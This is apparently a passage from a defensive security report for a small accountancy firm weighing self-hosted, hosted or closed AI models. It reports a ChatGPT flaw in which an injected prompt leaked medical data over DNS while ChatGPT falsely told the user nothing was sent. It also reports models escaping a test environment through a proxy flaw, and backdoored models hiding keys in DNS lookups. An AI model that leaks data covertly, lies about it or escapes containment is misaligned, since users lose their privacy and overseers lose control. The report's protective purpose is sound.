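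Most of the data thefts described so far required the stolen data to leave the victim's machine. The firm can block this with an allow-list, a short list of outside addresses the server may contact. An allow-list would have stopped an attacker from using Ollama's publishing feature to send out copied memory, and would have blocked the web address that received data from the malicious LiteLLM packages. It also has to cover DNS lookups, because a backdoored model can hide a key in the name it looks up.

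A server that only runs a model needs no internet access once the weights and software are installed, so the firm could block all outside connections between updates. An agent is harder to restrict because its tools need outside services. The firm has to add each new tool's services to a list of allowed connections, and if it forgets one, the assistant will seem broken to staff.

Data can still leave through an approved address. If GitHub is approved, for example, malware could put stolen data in a public repository there. An approved email service can deliver a client's file to anyone. The software that blocks other addresses may also have flaws. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the package proxy, the only route out that the testers had left open.

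### Narrowing the agent's permissions

Alhindi discusses Meta's Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and making changes or sending information out. The firm's assistant has all three, because it reads suppliers' invoices, searches client files and sends email. The simplest fix is to remove its ability to send email, so that it writes drafts and an employee sends them.

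Telling the model to be careful isn't enough. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that had to manage their own privileges, with 500 attacks on each model in each of two set-ups. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time when the agents chose each step as they went, and 79% when they planned the task first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they are better at following complex instructions.

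Limits outside the model work much better. Alhindi built a team of agents for a small firm's accounts department. One agent can read suppliers' email but can't pay anyone, another can approve payments, and a third can make them. seL4, a small operating-system core with mathematically proven security properties, enforces these limits. Alhindi then tested this kind of limit on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read.

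*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) used the same test for a program that checks every tool call before it runs, including where sensitive details came from. A payment can go ahead if an employee named the recipient, but the program refuses it if the name appears only in an untrusted document. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested another kind of checkpoint on its own set of 313 cases.

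| Study | Attacks that succeeded without limits | With limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | 48% | 7% | No significant loss of completed tasks |
| Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | 46% and 33% | 5% and 0% | 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks completed |
| Jing | 98.3% | 7.7% | 11.1% of legitimate actions wrongly refused |

The rates in the first two rows are low partly because some models ignored the planted instructions, which a backdoored model might not do. Alhindi also tested an attacker who controlled the agent's code, and seL4 still blocked 73% of attacks. That figure is probably a better guide to how well a firm would be protected against a malicious model. The remaining attacks presumably used tools the agent was allowed to use.

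A small firm is unlikely to run seL4, but it can apply the same idea with ordinary accounts, for example by giving the assistant read-only access to one client's folder at a time. Staff will then have to grant access more often. Narrow permissions also don't ensure that a permitted action is right, so an agent allowed to approve invoices can still approve a false one.

Official advice is stricter than any of these designs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also says a person should approve actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, including sending data out of the network. Clients' tax records are sensitive, so a firm that followed this advice would not give an agent access to them.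 The firm could still use a model without tools to answer questions about documents that an employee had selected.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

An agent needs API keys to use email and other services, but the keys don't have to be on the agent's machine. In Alhindi's system, a separate program called a relay adds the key to each request after it leaves the agent. A backdoored model that searched its own settings would find no keys to steal. This would also protect the keys from a malicious package on the agent's machine.

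A hijacked agent can still send requests through the relay, which lets it use a key it cannot read. The relay is also one more program to patch and, like LiteLLM, it becomes a valuable target if it holds every key.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing permanent keys with temporary ones that expire when a job is finished, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one. Some services offer only permanent keys, and the firm should at least give each of those the narrowest permissions available.

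### Patching quickly

A patch closes a known flaw, such as the one in Ollama, before more attackers learn to exploit it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at how security fixes spread among packages on Maven, a registry for Java software. When a fix came out before the flaw was publicly announced, projects usually didn't install it in time because they updated on their normal schedule. Few projects used an automatic update tool. Those that did had the shortest delays, but they may also have been more careful in other ways.

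A cooldown would delay urgent fixes along with every other update. PyPI points out that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, avoid this by skipping the cooldown for security updates. The firm should check that its own tools do the same. Updates can also break a working assistant, so someone has to test it after each one.

Patching quickly can't help before a fix exists. The Maven study found that, for some flaws, the public announcement came weeks or months before the repaired version. During that time the firm would have to rely on its firewall, switch off the affected feature or take the server offline.

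### Replacing credentials after an incident

If the firm discovers that it installed a malicious package, deleting the package isn't enough. Datadog Security Labs advises owners of machines with the malicious LiteLLM versions to assume that every credential on them has leaked, and to check whether the attackers left anything else behind.

Replacing stolen credentials stops thieves from using them in further attacks, as Akamai reports the March group did. The firm should rebuild the machine before putting new credentials on it, or any remaining malware could steal those too. It also has to cancel all the old credentials at the same time. Trivy's developer replaced its credentials in stages, which may have let an intruder read the new ones.

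For a small firm, this could mean a day or more without the assistant while someone tracks down every account it used. A list of keys made in advance would shorten the work. New credentials don't protect client files that thieves have already copied.

### The hidden channel in ChatGPT

Closed services can leak data too. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes a flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code and analyses uploaded files. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from this environment, but DNS lookups still worked. The researchers used these lookups to send out parts of a conversation, as JFrog researchers later did with their backdoored open model.

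The attack began with one malicious prompt, which a user might have pasted from a website that promised better answers or free access to paid features. From then on, ChatGPT could send the attacker summaries of each new message or text from uploaded files. An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up for a particular purpose, so the victim wouldn't have to paste anything.

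Check Point demonstrated this with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for permission before a custom GPT sends data to another company, but it did not ask in this case. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

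OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. Check Point doesn't report that any attacker had used it. The repair protected every customer at once, whereas each owner of an Ollama server had to install the fix for Ollama's memory leak. But until OpenAI acted, customers couldn't see or block the lookups. A firm with its own server could have restricted them if it had known to.

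### How do the three options compare?

The accountancy firm could run an open model itself, pay a hosting company to run one, or use a closed model.

| | Open model on the firm's server | Open model at a hosting company | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | The firm, and possibly the owner of a rented server | The firm and the host | The firm and the provider |
| Who patches? | The firm | The host, except for the firm's own tools | The provider, except for the firm's own tools |
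| Who can inspect the weights? | Anyone | Anyone, but the firm can't easily check that the host runs the same ones | The developer and any testers it allows |
| Who can withdraw the model? | Nobody outside the firm | The host, though the firm can take the same model elsewhere | The developer |
| What can a single failure expose? | The firm's files and keys | Data from many customers | Data from many customers |

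A firm that uses a hosting company to run an open model doesn't have to look after the server, and it can switch hosts without changing models. But it gives up much of the privacy that draws people to open models, and a smaller host may have fewer security staff than a large developer.

The contract matters with either outside service. New Zealand's NCSC warns that a provider may share equipment between customers, store data abroad, or leave it unclear who is responsible for which protections. It suggests contract terms that define these responsibilities, give customers a right to audit, and limit the use of their data for training. A twenty-person firm can rarely negotiate with a large AI company, so it would have to compare providers' standard terms.

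The table describes who runs the model, but many leaks start in other software. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* notes that LiteLLM connects developers to nearly every major model service. In March, a firm using LiteLLM with a closed model could have lost the same credentials as one using it with an open model.

### Is self-hosting private by default?

By default, self-hosting keeps a firm's questions and files from the model's developer, but it doesn't automatically protect them from anyone else. A server with no login can give strangers access to the documents connected to it, and a poisoned package can send the firm's keys to an attacker without involving the model. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, finds that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks.

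Self-hosting protects client data well if the firm meets some fairly demanding conditions. The server must be reachable only by staff and unable to contact unapproved addresses, including through DNS. The firm must install specific package versions and have someone who patches them. The model must either have no tools or need a person's approval to send anything. The firm must also protect any stored conversations and backups, since these may contain the same client details as the original files.

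A model that only answers questions can meet these conditions much more easily than an agent. Its server can stay offline most of the time, so even a backdoored model would have no direct way to contact an attacker, though it could still give a wrong answer about a client's tax.

### Is a closed service safer for a small team?

A closed service is probably safer for a team with nobody to maintain a server, if the team uses the provider's own app and may lawfully share the data. The provider then patches the server, runs the login system and watches for attacks. Staff still need strong passwords and should avoid unfamiliar prompts and custom assistants, as the ChatGPT flaw shows.

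This advantage shrinks if the accountant builds an agent around the closed model. She again has to manage packages, keys, permissions and outgoing traffic, and the provider can do little about a mistake in her code. If the agent has full access to the document store, a malicious invoice might cause even a closed model to misuse the firm's documents.

A closed service is also the wrong choice if clients' contracts or the law forbid sending the data to an outside company. In that case, a firm without technical staff could pay a contractor to set up and maintain a private server, or avoid using AI on those files. A badly maintained server would keep the data from the AI company but could still expose it to other outsiders.
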